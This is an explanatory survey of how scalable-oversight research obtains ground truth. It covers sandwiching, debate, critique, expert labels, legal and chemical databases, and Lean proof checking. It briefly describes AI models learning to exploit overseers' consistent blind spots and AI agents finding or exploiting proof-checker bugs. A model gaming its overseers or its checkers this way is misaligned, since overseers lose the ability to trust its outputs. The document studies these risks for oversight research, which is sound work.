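# Institutional records as ground truth for research on scalable oversight

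## Scalable oversight and the need for known answers

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that develops methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. The supervisor, or overseer, may be a person or a weaker AI model, and has to tell good output from bad, either to train a system or to decide whether to rely on what it has produced. The problem has grown as AI systems have become more capable. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues framed it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts. Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) considered systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand", whose overseers might lack the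 ability as well as the time to check their work.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty of oversight with a language model that reads several hundred pages of a company's records and reports whether the company has broken each of a set of laws, with a yes or no for each. Nothing in the answers shows whether they are right. A yes is easier to check than a no, because the overseer can ask for the offending page, whereas a no is a claim about every page. The obvious way to confirm a no is to have an expert read the whole file, which Guan and colleagues consider unreasonably expensive for a single training label.

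When overseers guess whether an answer is right, the model learns from their guesses. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes this danger using two rewards: R, the score that fallible overseers give, and R*, the score the answer deserves, which nobody can observe. Random noise in R tends to average out over many examples, but a consistent blind spot does not. If the model can predict the difference R − R*, training on R rewards answers that merely look right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that in AI-written safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

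### Scoring a method for unanswerable questions

Scalable oversight methods are meant for questions the overseer cannot answer, but testing whether a method works requires someone to have the answers. Without them, researchers cannot distinguish a method that succeeds from one that fails with great confidence. Deployment has provided little evidence so far. *Comprehension Audits* reported no known documented case, as of October 2026, of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. The evidence therefore comes from experiments, which need ground truth, the answer against which researchers score an output or an overseer's verdict.

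*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) represents ground truth as a function v that assigns true or false to every statement under review. The function determines which verdicts are correct, and neither the model nor the overseer may consult it during the review. A theorist can simply posit v, but an experimenter has to obtain the correct answers from somewhere and keep them from the overseer.

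Sandwiching is the best-known way of doing that. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version the following year. Researchers pick a task on which a model already does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help or anything the experts have written. When they think they have succeeded, the experts grade the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts. The non-experts are in the position that everyone may one day be in with more capable systems. They can revise their approach as often as they like before the experts grade it, and the researchers can then change the method and run the cycle again. The aim is to find a method that works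 on the first attempt when there are no experts to check the result.

Bowman and colleagues gave their participants multiple-choice questions from two existing collections. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which the participants could not read in full within a five-minute limit.

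| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and model together beat either one alone, an encouraging result, but no experts took part. Bowman and colleagues openly explain that they relaxed the sandwiching design by using the stored answer keys of MMLU and QuALITY in place of experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which could never happen in real use. The researchers excluded one participant from each group of five because these two did so well unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) that their results would not test oversight.

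Experimenters still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who cannot reliably tell whether a model has built the software they wanted, and measures how near their supervision comes to an expert's. Other experiments do without people. In Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, a weak model stands in for humans and a strong model for the systems that humans may someday have to oversee. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

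PGR = (strong model's score after weak supervision − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best attainable score − weak model's score)

A value of 0 means that the strong model performs only as well as its weak teacher, and 1 means that weak supervision brought out the strong model's full ability. Every term in the fraction is a test result, so none of them can be computed without ground truth.

### What the overseer can do

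Sandwiching is a way to test oversight methods, but it doesn't specify what the overseer does with the model. Bowman's participants just chatted with it. The better-known proposals are more structured.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and the overseer picks the more convincing one. The opponent is meant to expose a false answer that the overseer could not detect alone. Guan and colleagues point out that this assumes one debater is arguing for the truth.

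In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and replies to the overseer's questions, with no opponent. This is close to how people use chatbots, but researchers mainly use it as a baseline for evaluating debate. Some experimenters assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time. Others let it defend its own answer, which is a fairer comparison because the consultant never has to argue for an answer it would not have given.

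In critique, a model lists the faults it finds in an answer, its own or another model's, and the overseer uses the list to judge the answer. Critics sometimes report faults that do not exist, so the overseer has to check the critic too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) combines critique with debate by having a critic agree or disagree with a proposer's solution. Results for debate in general have been uneven.

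A verifiable reward is a training reward computed by a checker, a program that takes a claim and returns a verdict. For example, the checker might run a model's code against a set of tests and reward the model if the code passes. The reward does not depend on the opinion of an overseer, whether a person or a learned model of human preference. Elasky and colleagues observe that current training produces models that rival the best humans in domains where programs can verify the outcome, but that lag behind in fuzzier work such as creative writing and designing experiments.

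Overseers most need help with tasks whose answers are hard to check. Yet Elasky and colleagues tested debate on competitive programming and abstract logic puzzles, because they needed ground truth to audit the overseer's verdicts. They describe the idea that their result transfers to domains without such ground truth as a hypothesis for further work.

### The trouble with asking experts

Researchers pay specialists to supply the answers, but this is expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a cost of up to $500 an hour for labels from oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours each. The answer key alone could require a large budget, even for an experiment that compares a few oversight methods over a few hundred questions.

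*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the fact that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, so there may be no single person who can answer a question that spans several specialties. It explores using specialists' partial judgements instead. For example, a cardiologist who cannot name the right diagnosis may still be able to rule out one of the options.

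In physics, AI can now produce an answer for a few dollars that can still take an expert a working day to check by hand. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, and they doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. One problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from the theory of black holes, in a four-dimensional model. A coauthor of an earlier paper on the five-dimensional version needed about a day to adapt that calculation, and other experts working without AI would have needed several days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search and its own scripts, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3.

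Experts are also wrong fairly often. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as errors. When they went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and after the corrections Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case. Sandwiching experiments need experts who are more reliable than the model, and for calculations like these it is hard to say who those experts are.

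Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They had physicists re-examine six widely used physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on public exercises and exams, the auditors looked at 152 cases in which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 148 of these failures to the benchmark or its grader and four to the model. Some of the grading errors had nothing to do with expertise. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same number written as √6P/18. But on an expert-written benchmark of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, the auditors repaired 29 questions or reference answers and removed another. For CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges, Ansari and colleagues could find the people and expertise to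 examine only 56.

The figure of 148 out of 152 is a share of apparent failures, and the share of bad questions among all questions is much lower. But apparent failures matter more for oversight research. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes its questions from three expert-level benchmarks, chosen because frontier models often fail on them. One of the three is Humanity's Last Exam, whose physics questions Ansari and colleagues audited and found full of errors. Selecting for failures gives an overseer mistakes to catch, but it also selects for wrong answer keys, because a correct answer scored against a wrong key is recorded as a failure. An overseer who sides with the correct answer is then marked wrong. This makes good oversight look worse than it is. The size of the effect in that experiment is unknown, because the physics audit gives no error rate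 for the multiple-choice questions used there, which span many other subjects.

### Answers that institutions already keep

Institutions can settle questions, as can specialists hired for an experiment. Many institutions keep a record, meaning a set of entries made under stated rules, because their own members need to look things up. Others maintain a procedure that computes a verdict. The following four claims each come from a different field.

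In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can check each step of a model's proof that there is no largest prime number, as long as the proof is written in the checker's formal language. In chemistry, a compound database such as PubChem, which the US National Institutes of Health maintain, can confirm a model's claim that caffeine has the formula C₈H₁₀N₄O₂. In scholarship, a bibliographic database can confirm that Watson and Crick published their structure of DNA in *Nature* in 1953, because it lists the authors, journal and year. In law, a citator, which records how later decisions treated an earlier one, can refute the claim that US courts must still follow *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the 1984 decision that told them to defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. That claim was true until the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June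 2024.

Mathematicians, chemists, librarians and lawyers build these records at their own expense, for purposes other than AI research, and have their own reasons to correct the errors they find. One more lookup adds almost no expense, and an experimenter can withhold the entry from the overseer and consult it afterwards, much as a sandwiching experiment keeps its experts away from the overseer. In the formal theory of oversight, human judgment and queries to an external database are interchangeable. Guan and colleagues represent both as an "oracle", a black box that the verifier consults as seldom as possible.

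Institutional records differ in what they can settle. The entry for caffeine does not show whether caffeine relieves a headache. A legal database can confirm that a statute exists and is in force, but no database will contain the answer for the company with its hundreds of pages unless a court has already ruled on the matter. Records also have gaps and mistakes.

One could call this resource institutionally structured ground truth. No field uses this description as a term, which is partly why the relevant work is hard to find. It is scattered across theorem proving, chemical informatics, the study of citations, legal research and machine learning. All of it raises the questions of what researchers can use such records to measure about an overseer or a method of oversight, and how much of what they learn still holds for a question like the company's, where there is no answer to look up.

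## How an institution's records settle a claim

To check a claim automatically, a program has to turn a sentence into something it can look up or compute. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, describes a typical checker for Ukrainian law. Ovcharov asked five AI systems 100 legal questions to find out how many of the statutes they cited were real. The checker extracts each citation from an answer, puts it in a standard form, looks it up among the statute articles that Ukrainian courts have cited in their decisions, and returns a verdict. A mistake at any of these steps can make the verdict wrong.

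### From a sentence to a verdict

The program finds citations by matching text patterns for references to the Constitution or to one of sixteen legal codes. It doesn't check references to other laws or claims made without a citation. The score's formal definition gives a perfect 1 to an answer with no recognisable citation, although Ovcharov leaves such answers out of the averages. Claims in ordinary prose are harder to extract. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose grading legal answers claim by claim. They count a statement as a claim if changing its truth would plausibly change what the user does. A model can suggest which statements qualify, but they want a legally trained reviewer to check its selection.

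The program next converts each citation to a standard form, a pair made up of the code and the article number. It has to do this because Ukrainian texts abbreviate the codes inconsistently and the words change their endings with the grammar, as Ovcharov explains in a companion paper, *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026). If the program mistakes the Criminal Procedure Code for the Criminal Code, Article 42 on the rights of a suspect becomes an unrelated article that also exists, so the lookup succeeds. The pair also omits the paragraph, so a citation of the wrong paragraph passes. In chemistry, the same step means recognising that "caffeine" and "1,3,7-trimethylxanthine" are names for one compound. In mathematics, it means translating a theorem from prose into the checker's formal language, and a bad translation can leave a model with a valid proof of the wrong statement.

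A lookup can fail for several reasons. The five systems produced 1,108 distinct citations to the codes, and four were missing from the larger of two versions of Ovcharov's record. Two of the four were invented, since the systems cited Article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at Article 193, and Article 1522 of the Civil Code, which ends at Article 1308. The third, Article 210 of the Labour Code, is real, but no decision in the record cites it. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code. That code runs to Article 265, but a separate register of legislation has no text for Articles 261, 262 or 264 in any edition. Parliament may have repealed Article 261, or the register may have a gap.

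The designer of a checker decides what verdict to return when the lookup fails. "Not found" means only that the record has no such entry. Reporting it as an invention by the model assumes that the record contains nearly all the true items of its kind. This assumption failed with Ovcharov's smaller version, where all 54 rejected citations that Ovcharov traced were correct. It also had no entries for the Constitution, and the program passed every constitutional citation, which Ovcharov at first reported as perfect accuracy. Computed verdicts need the same care, because a theorem can be true even if a proof checker rejects a proof of it.

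### Three ways a record can be right

Even a faultless lookup is only as reliable as the entry it finds, and entries can be correct in different ways. The philosopher John Searle distinguishes institutional facts, which exist only because people collectively accept them, from brute facts, which do not depend on anyone's acceptance. *Status functions and institutional facts* (Searle, 2015) gives the example of a twenty-dollar bill. It is a brute fact that the object is a piece of paper and an institutional fact that it is a twenty-dollar bill. A rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C" connects the two, and applying it creates a new fact.

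A court creates a fact of this kind when it overrules a decision. *Chevron* stopped binding US courts because the Supreme Court declared it overruled, and no later observation could show that it had remained binding. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) classes such statements, along with "I resign" and "You're fired", as declarations, which become true when someone in the right institutional position successfully makes them.

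The database entry about the court's decision only represents the decision, and it can be wrong. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), an exchange between the philosophers Barry Smith and John Searle, Smith objects that a trace on a bank's computer only represents money. Searle, who had written that such traces are a form of money, concedes the point. Similarly, if a citator's editors miss an overruling, the old decision has still lost its force and the citator is wrong. Smith's examples include land registers in which the East German administration blacked out the owners' titles and wrote in new ones. Decades later, several people could hold titles to the same house.

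Other entries report observations. An assay is a laboratory test, for instance of how strongly a compound blocks an enzyme, and an assay entry gives the measured value. How the compound behaves is a brute fact that no institution can change by editing the entry, and the entry is wrong if an impure sample or a misplaced decimal point has distorted the value. In *What is an Institution?*, Searle applies the same distinction to whole subjects, saying that economics, unlike physics or chemistry, is largely concerned with institutional facts.

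A derivation certified by a proof checker does not fit neatly into either of Searle's categories, because people neither make a theorem true by declaring it nor observe it with an instrument. The checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules, and anyone who doubts the result can run the checker again.

The difference matters when a model's answer conflicts with the record. If the answer is that a compound is inactive but the assay entry lists it as active, the answer may be right, and an experimenter may have to repeat the measurement to find out. But a reader can refute the claim that *Chevron* still binds the courts by reading the later decision that overruled it.

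Retractions are a borderline case. A journal's retraction notice creates the institutional fact that the paper is retracted. It doesn't by itself establish the brute fact that the findings are wrong, though people often read it that way. The *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, list unreliable findings as a ground for retraction, but also plagiarism, duplicate publication, unethical research and an undisclosed competing interest. A journal can therefore retract a paper for plagiarism even if its findings are true.

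According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's later revision made unverifiable authorship a ground for retraction. It also covers batch retractions, in which publishers withdraw hundreds or thousands of papers at once, often because of paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, acknowledged that batch retractions sometimes include authors who had no part in the fraud. COPE now recommends offering these authors a fresh review before the notices appear.

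Searle describes a mixed category of speech act that nearly fits retractions. A baseball umpire who calls a runner out makes a factual claim, which may be false, and also gives a ruling. Once the call has survived any appeal, the runner counts as out in the game, in Searle's words, "regardless of the facts in the case". A retraction likewise takes effect even if the editor misread the evidence. But scientists still want to know whether the finding is true, whereas the game can continue without anyone establishing whether the runner was really out. A retraction database can therefore settle whether a journal has retracted a paper, but it provides only evidence about whether the finding is true. The lack of a retraction is even weaker evidence, because journals can take years just to start an investigation.

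### How much a claim asserts

The same entry can thus settle one claim and leave a closely related one open. It helps to sort claims into levels by how much they assert: that a source exists, that its details are right, that it relates to other sources in a given way, that it supports a particular statement, or that the conclusion is sound.

Taranukhin and Shwartz give an example that passes at the lower levels and fails higher up. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The model answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists and sets a 30-day limit. But the next provision, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the cited rule does not support the answer for this person. Anyone who relied on that answer on day 40 would give up an appeal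 they could still file. A checker whose standard form for citations kept only "Rule 4" could not tell the two provisions apart.

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023, since extended to mid-2026) separates three questions about an answer in legal research: whether the system found relevant material, what legal status that material has, and whether it supports the answer's specific statements. Researchers often measure only one of these and call the result reliability. The table applies the finer division into levels to the four kinds of record from the previous section.

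| Level of claim | Mathematics | Chemistry | Scholarship | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source or object exists | Yes, for a theorem in a formal library | Yes, if the database lists the compound | Yes, if the database lists the paper | Yes, if the database holds the case or statute |
| Its details are right | Yes, to the exact statement | Yes for a formula; measured values may be wrong | Yes for authors, journal and year | Yes for court, date and wording |
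| How it relates to other sources | Yes: the checker can list the results a proof uses | Partly: programs can compare structures | Partly: citations and retractions, but rarely the reason for a citation | Partly: overrulings and repeals that editors have entered |
| It supports the statement | Yes, once someone has formalised the statement | Partly, for a property measured under the same conditions | No, someone has to read the paper | No, someone has to read it against the facts |
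| The conclusion is sound | Yes for the formal theorem, no for what people take it to mean | No, if it needs a new experiment | No | No, unless a court has decided that very question |

Automatic checking mostly stops working at or just above the third level. In mathematics, however, it also works at the two highest levels, because supporting a claim in a formal proof means deriving it.

*Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) describes a checker for Indian law that works at that third level. It consults a graph that links cases and statutes by relations such as "cites" and "overrules". In Bose's worked example, a Sessions Court has refused a user's bail application, and the user asks whether they can apply again. The model answers that they can apply to the High Court under section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure if they show fresh grounds or changed circumstances, and it cites a 2004 Supreme Court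 case. The checker finds the case in the graph and finds no later case that overrules it, no mark of repeal on section 439, and no conflict between sources. It returns "VALID" with a confidence of 1.0.

This verdict has two problems. India replaced that Code with a new one in July 2024, except for proceedings already under way, so the entry for section 439 was out of date. Also, Bose describes the 2004 case as being about showing fresh grounds after a refusal by a coordinate bench, meaning one of equal standing. A Sessions Court ranks below a High Court, so the case may not support the advice at all. None of the checker's queries tests for that, although Bose's formal definition of a valid claim requires that the sources ground it. Bose does warn that "VALID" means only that the cited cases are in the graph and that no overruling or conflict was detected there, not that the answer is correct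 in law.

Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest that a language model could propose labels for how well a source supports a claim, such as "direct", "partial" or "contradiction", with experts confirming the labels for high-risk claims. They expect errors in both directions. The model may accept a source that is on topic but doesn't support the claim, or reject a legitimate inference by reading the source too strictly. Their pilot used 18 answers that they wrote themselves, so it shows how the labels work but doesn't measure how often real systems fail. Many of the sources in the pilot supported only a narrower claim than the answer made.

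### What makes a record useful for research

An experimenter choosing a record should first ask who has the authority to make its entries. Bose's graph covers decisions by Indian courts, but a language model extracted its links from the text of the judgments. A link marked "overrules" therefore reflects that model's reading and doesn't carry the court's authority, so scoring another model against it partly compares one model with another.

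What an empty search result shows depends on how complete the record is. Ukrainian law requires courts to publish every decision within five days, which makes their register unusually complete. Ovcharov's record was a partial copy of that register, and even a full copy would list only the articles of law that some court had cited. A register of legislation is a better place to check whether an article exists.

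Entries need dates because many claims, like the one about *Chevron*, are true only for a time. The record as a whole needs dated copies too. Routine maintenance overwrote Ovcharov's smaller version within ten weeks, so nobody can now rerun the original evaluation against it. Taranukhin and Shwartz want each test question tied to a frozen copy of the sources.

A correction procedure lets an institution remove errors from its record. Corrections also change scores, so an experimenter needs the frozen copy to reproduce an old result and the corrected record to check whether that result was right.

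The record should also be independent of the system under test. One of the five systems Ovcharov tested, LEX Chat, is a product of his own company and searches the same collection of court decisions used to build the record. It scored highest when checked against the smaller version of the record, and in the first version of the paper Ovcharov took this as evidence that searching real decisions makes citations more accurate. He now considers the comparison circular, because LEX Chat scored better for drawing on the same material as the checker, and he sees no way to fix it without a record built from a different source.

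### Why checking has to be cheaper than producing

An experiment or a training run may need thousands of verdicts, which is practical only if checking an answer takes much less work than producing one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) argues that many tasks are like this, such as sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. From this he derives verifier's law, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what counts as a good solution, a program can check a solution within seconds and check many at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed.

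Wei says the asymmetry doesn't hold for every task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei adds that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a maths problem or tests for a program.

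Institutions have already recorded answers on a very large scale. Without a bibliographic database, confirming that a paper exists could mean a trip to a library. The essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own means of checking, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that can be checked only because someone already holds the answers. Formal proofs belong to the first group, so a proof checker can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. Most lookups belong to the second, and they are easy only where someone has already made the entry.

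Lookups also tend to fail Wei's condition that the result should track quality. A program can quickly check that millions of citations exist, but the answer about the appeal deadline cited a real rule and was still wrong. Checking whether the answer was right took a reader who knew both provisions and the facts of the case.

As evidence for his law, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He adds that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, which weakens his evidence because it leaves few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. His stronger prediction, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, goes well beyond this evidence. Alignment researchers also disagree about how far the asymmetry extends. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth's best guess is that he and Paul Christiano,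 one of the originators of debate, disagree largely because Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy.

### Other fields with linked documents

Bose suggests that the approach extends to any field where reasoning must be traceable and auditable, such as compliance monitoring, patent analysis, telecom regulation and clinical guidelines. Bose argues that the governing documents in these fields, like those in law, form graphs of rules, exceptions and precedents.

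Bose offers no test outside Indian law, and the evidence within Indian law is thin. The evaluation used 51 judgments and ten questions. Seven questions timed out on an ordinary computer, and only one of the other three produced citations to check. In a separate test, the checker accepted eight real cases and rejected two invented ones, but that test didn't include the harder case of a real judgment missing from the graph.

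The candidate fields also differ in what their records can settle. A patent office creates a patent by granting it, so its register can settle whether a patent exists. Whether the invention was new depends on everything published before, which no register covers. Clinical guidelines refer to one another and to trials, but different medical bodies publish conflicting guidelines, and no supreme court can overrule one of them. Whether a treatment works also depends on what happens to patients, not on an institution's decision. In compliance, a database can supply the law, but the evidence of what a company did is mostly in the company's own files.

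A graph of documents helps a checker with the third level of claim, how sources relate to one another. It doesn't give anyone the authority to make the entries or a reason to keep them complete and up to date. A record can also be useful without rules and precedents. For example, a checker can settle what the formula of caffeine is by using a compound database, which contains neither.

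## Formal proofs and what a proof checker certifies

Automatic checking reaches furthest in mathematics, because a formal proof establishes its own conclusion. Mathematicians write and check such proofs with programs called proof assistants. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 an Anthropic model produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

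### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement describes a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that kind. Here is a complete theorem, with its proof, that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. The letter h stands for a proof of "p and q", which is a pair in which h.1 proves p and h.2 proves q. The expression after the sign combines them in the opposite order. Lean would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ because the first place needs a proof of q and h.1 proves p. Long proofs work the same way, with millions of pieces that each have to fit.

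A small program called the kernel makes the final check. It examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it, or how many failed attempts came first. An overseer who can't follow any of the steps can still use the result.

Proofs can also cite earlier results. Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, is a record in much the same sense as a compound database. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. A proof that needs a well-known inequality can use the version in mathlib, which the kernel has also checked.

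### What the verdict depends on

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it: whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel agrees. A computer can answer all but the first.

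Compiling a proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Axioms need checking because Lean lets users assume whatever they like, including the theorem they are meant to prove. It also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for missing steps. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a proof assumes, including any hidden assumption or missing step, but the list still needs some interpretation. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026), an audit of the 26 Lean files behind one personal website, found eight theorems whose lists included the axiom of choice, although the site's pages did not mention it. In the example the audit works through,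 a new release of Lean had changed the proof of a library fact, but the theorem meant exactly what it had before. A program that compared the list with a saved copy would reject a correct claim.

The kernel can have bugs as well. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you keep halving a number when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the invalid disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, attributes Lean's acceptance to a programming error in the kernel, not a flaw in Lean's logic, in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). He and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after they received a report that isolated the bug.

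Experts drew different lessons from this. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile, since he knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura points out that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, and that nanoda's had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's, so users with current versions of both would have been safe. That is a fair defence of double-checking, but it assumes that nobody deliberately looks for a bug in each checker, and AI models have become good at finding them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a spike in such discoveries in 2026, though he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

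Lean's developers have responded by proving properties of the kernels themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, was written by Claude under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, together with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent and doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language with a different compiler. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of mathlib in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people rushed to check it with con-leche, according to Breitner.

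### Proving the wrong theorem

If several kernels agree and the list of axioms is clean, the remaining danger is that the theorem is not the one its readers have in mind. Suppose someone wants to state that subtracting a number and then adding it back changes nothing:

```
theorem sub_then_add (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on. They include no negative numbers, so subtraction on them in Lean stops at zero. For a = 2 and b = 3, a − b is 0, and adding 3 gives 3 instead of 2. The statement (a − b) + b = a is therefore well formed but false. Requiring b to be at most a would fix it, as would using the integers.

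This mistake does little damage, because a false statement has no proof and whoever tries to prove it will eventually notice. Buzzard gives a similar example on Xena. A natural-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false in Lean because ℕ includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake that makes a statement false blocks the proof, but one that makes it easier to prove is worse, because the kernel accepts the proof and only a reader can catch the mistake. In Lean, for example, "2 − 3 = 0" is a theorem about the natural numbers, and someone who reads it as ordinary arithmetic will think a false statement has been proved. A statement that includes a condition nothing can satisfy is also provable, whatever it concludes, because anything follows from such a condition.

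That reading is harder for some theorems than for others. Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines to state, however long its proof is. But a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. To confirm that it proves the right theorem, someone would have to read around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

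Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a good argument against some errors. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the argument doesn't rule out a definition so broad that it covers groups it shouldn't, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

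OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that it published some formalisations before they were finished. Artificial Wasteland found thirteen statements on its own pages that overstated what the Lean files proved, even though six kernels accepted all 26 files. Both counts cover mismatches between what a text says was proved and what its code proves. The share of AI translations that quietly state a different theorem could be higher or lower, and expert readers would be needed to find out.

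Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for formal proof to supplement existing mathematical practice, with subject experts guiding how its libraries are built and maintained. The recommendations came from thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026.

### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, both with Lean versions, of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix A the formulas are

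det(A) = Σ sgn(σ) · a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) · … · aₙ,σ(n)

perm(A) = Σ a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) · … · aₙ,σ(n)

where the sum runs over every way σ of picking one entry from each row so that no two share a column, and sgn(σ) is +1 or −1. Without the signs, the problem becomes much harder. There is a method for computing the determinant in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of n. VP is the class of polynomials that have such methods. VNP is a larger class, and the permanent is among its hardest members, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. If the permanent has no method of this kind, the two classes differ.

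Anthropic's theorem is that, for large n, computing the permanent takes at least 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3) operations, for some positive constant c. With logarithms to base 2, this equals n to the power c(log n)^(1/3). That exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the number required could be far above either bound.

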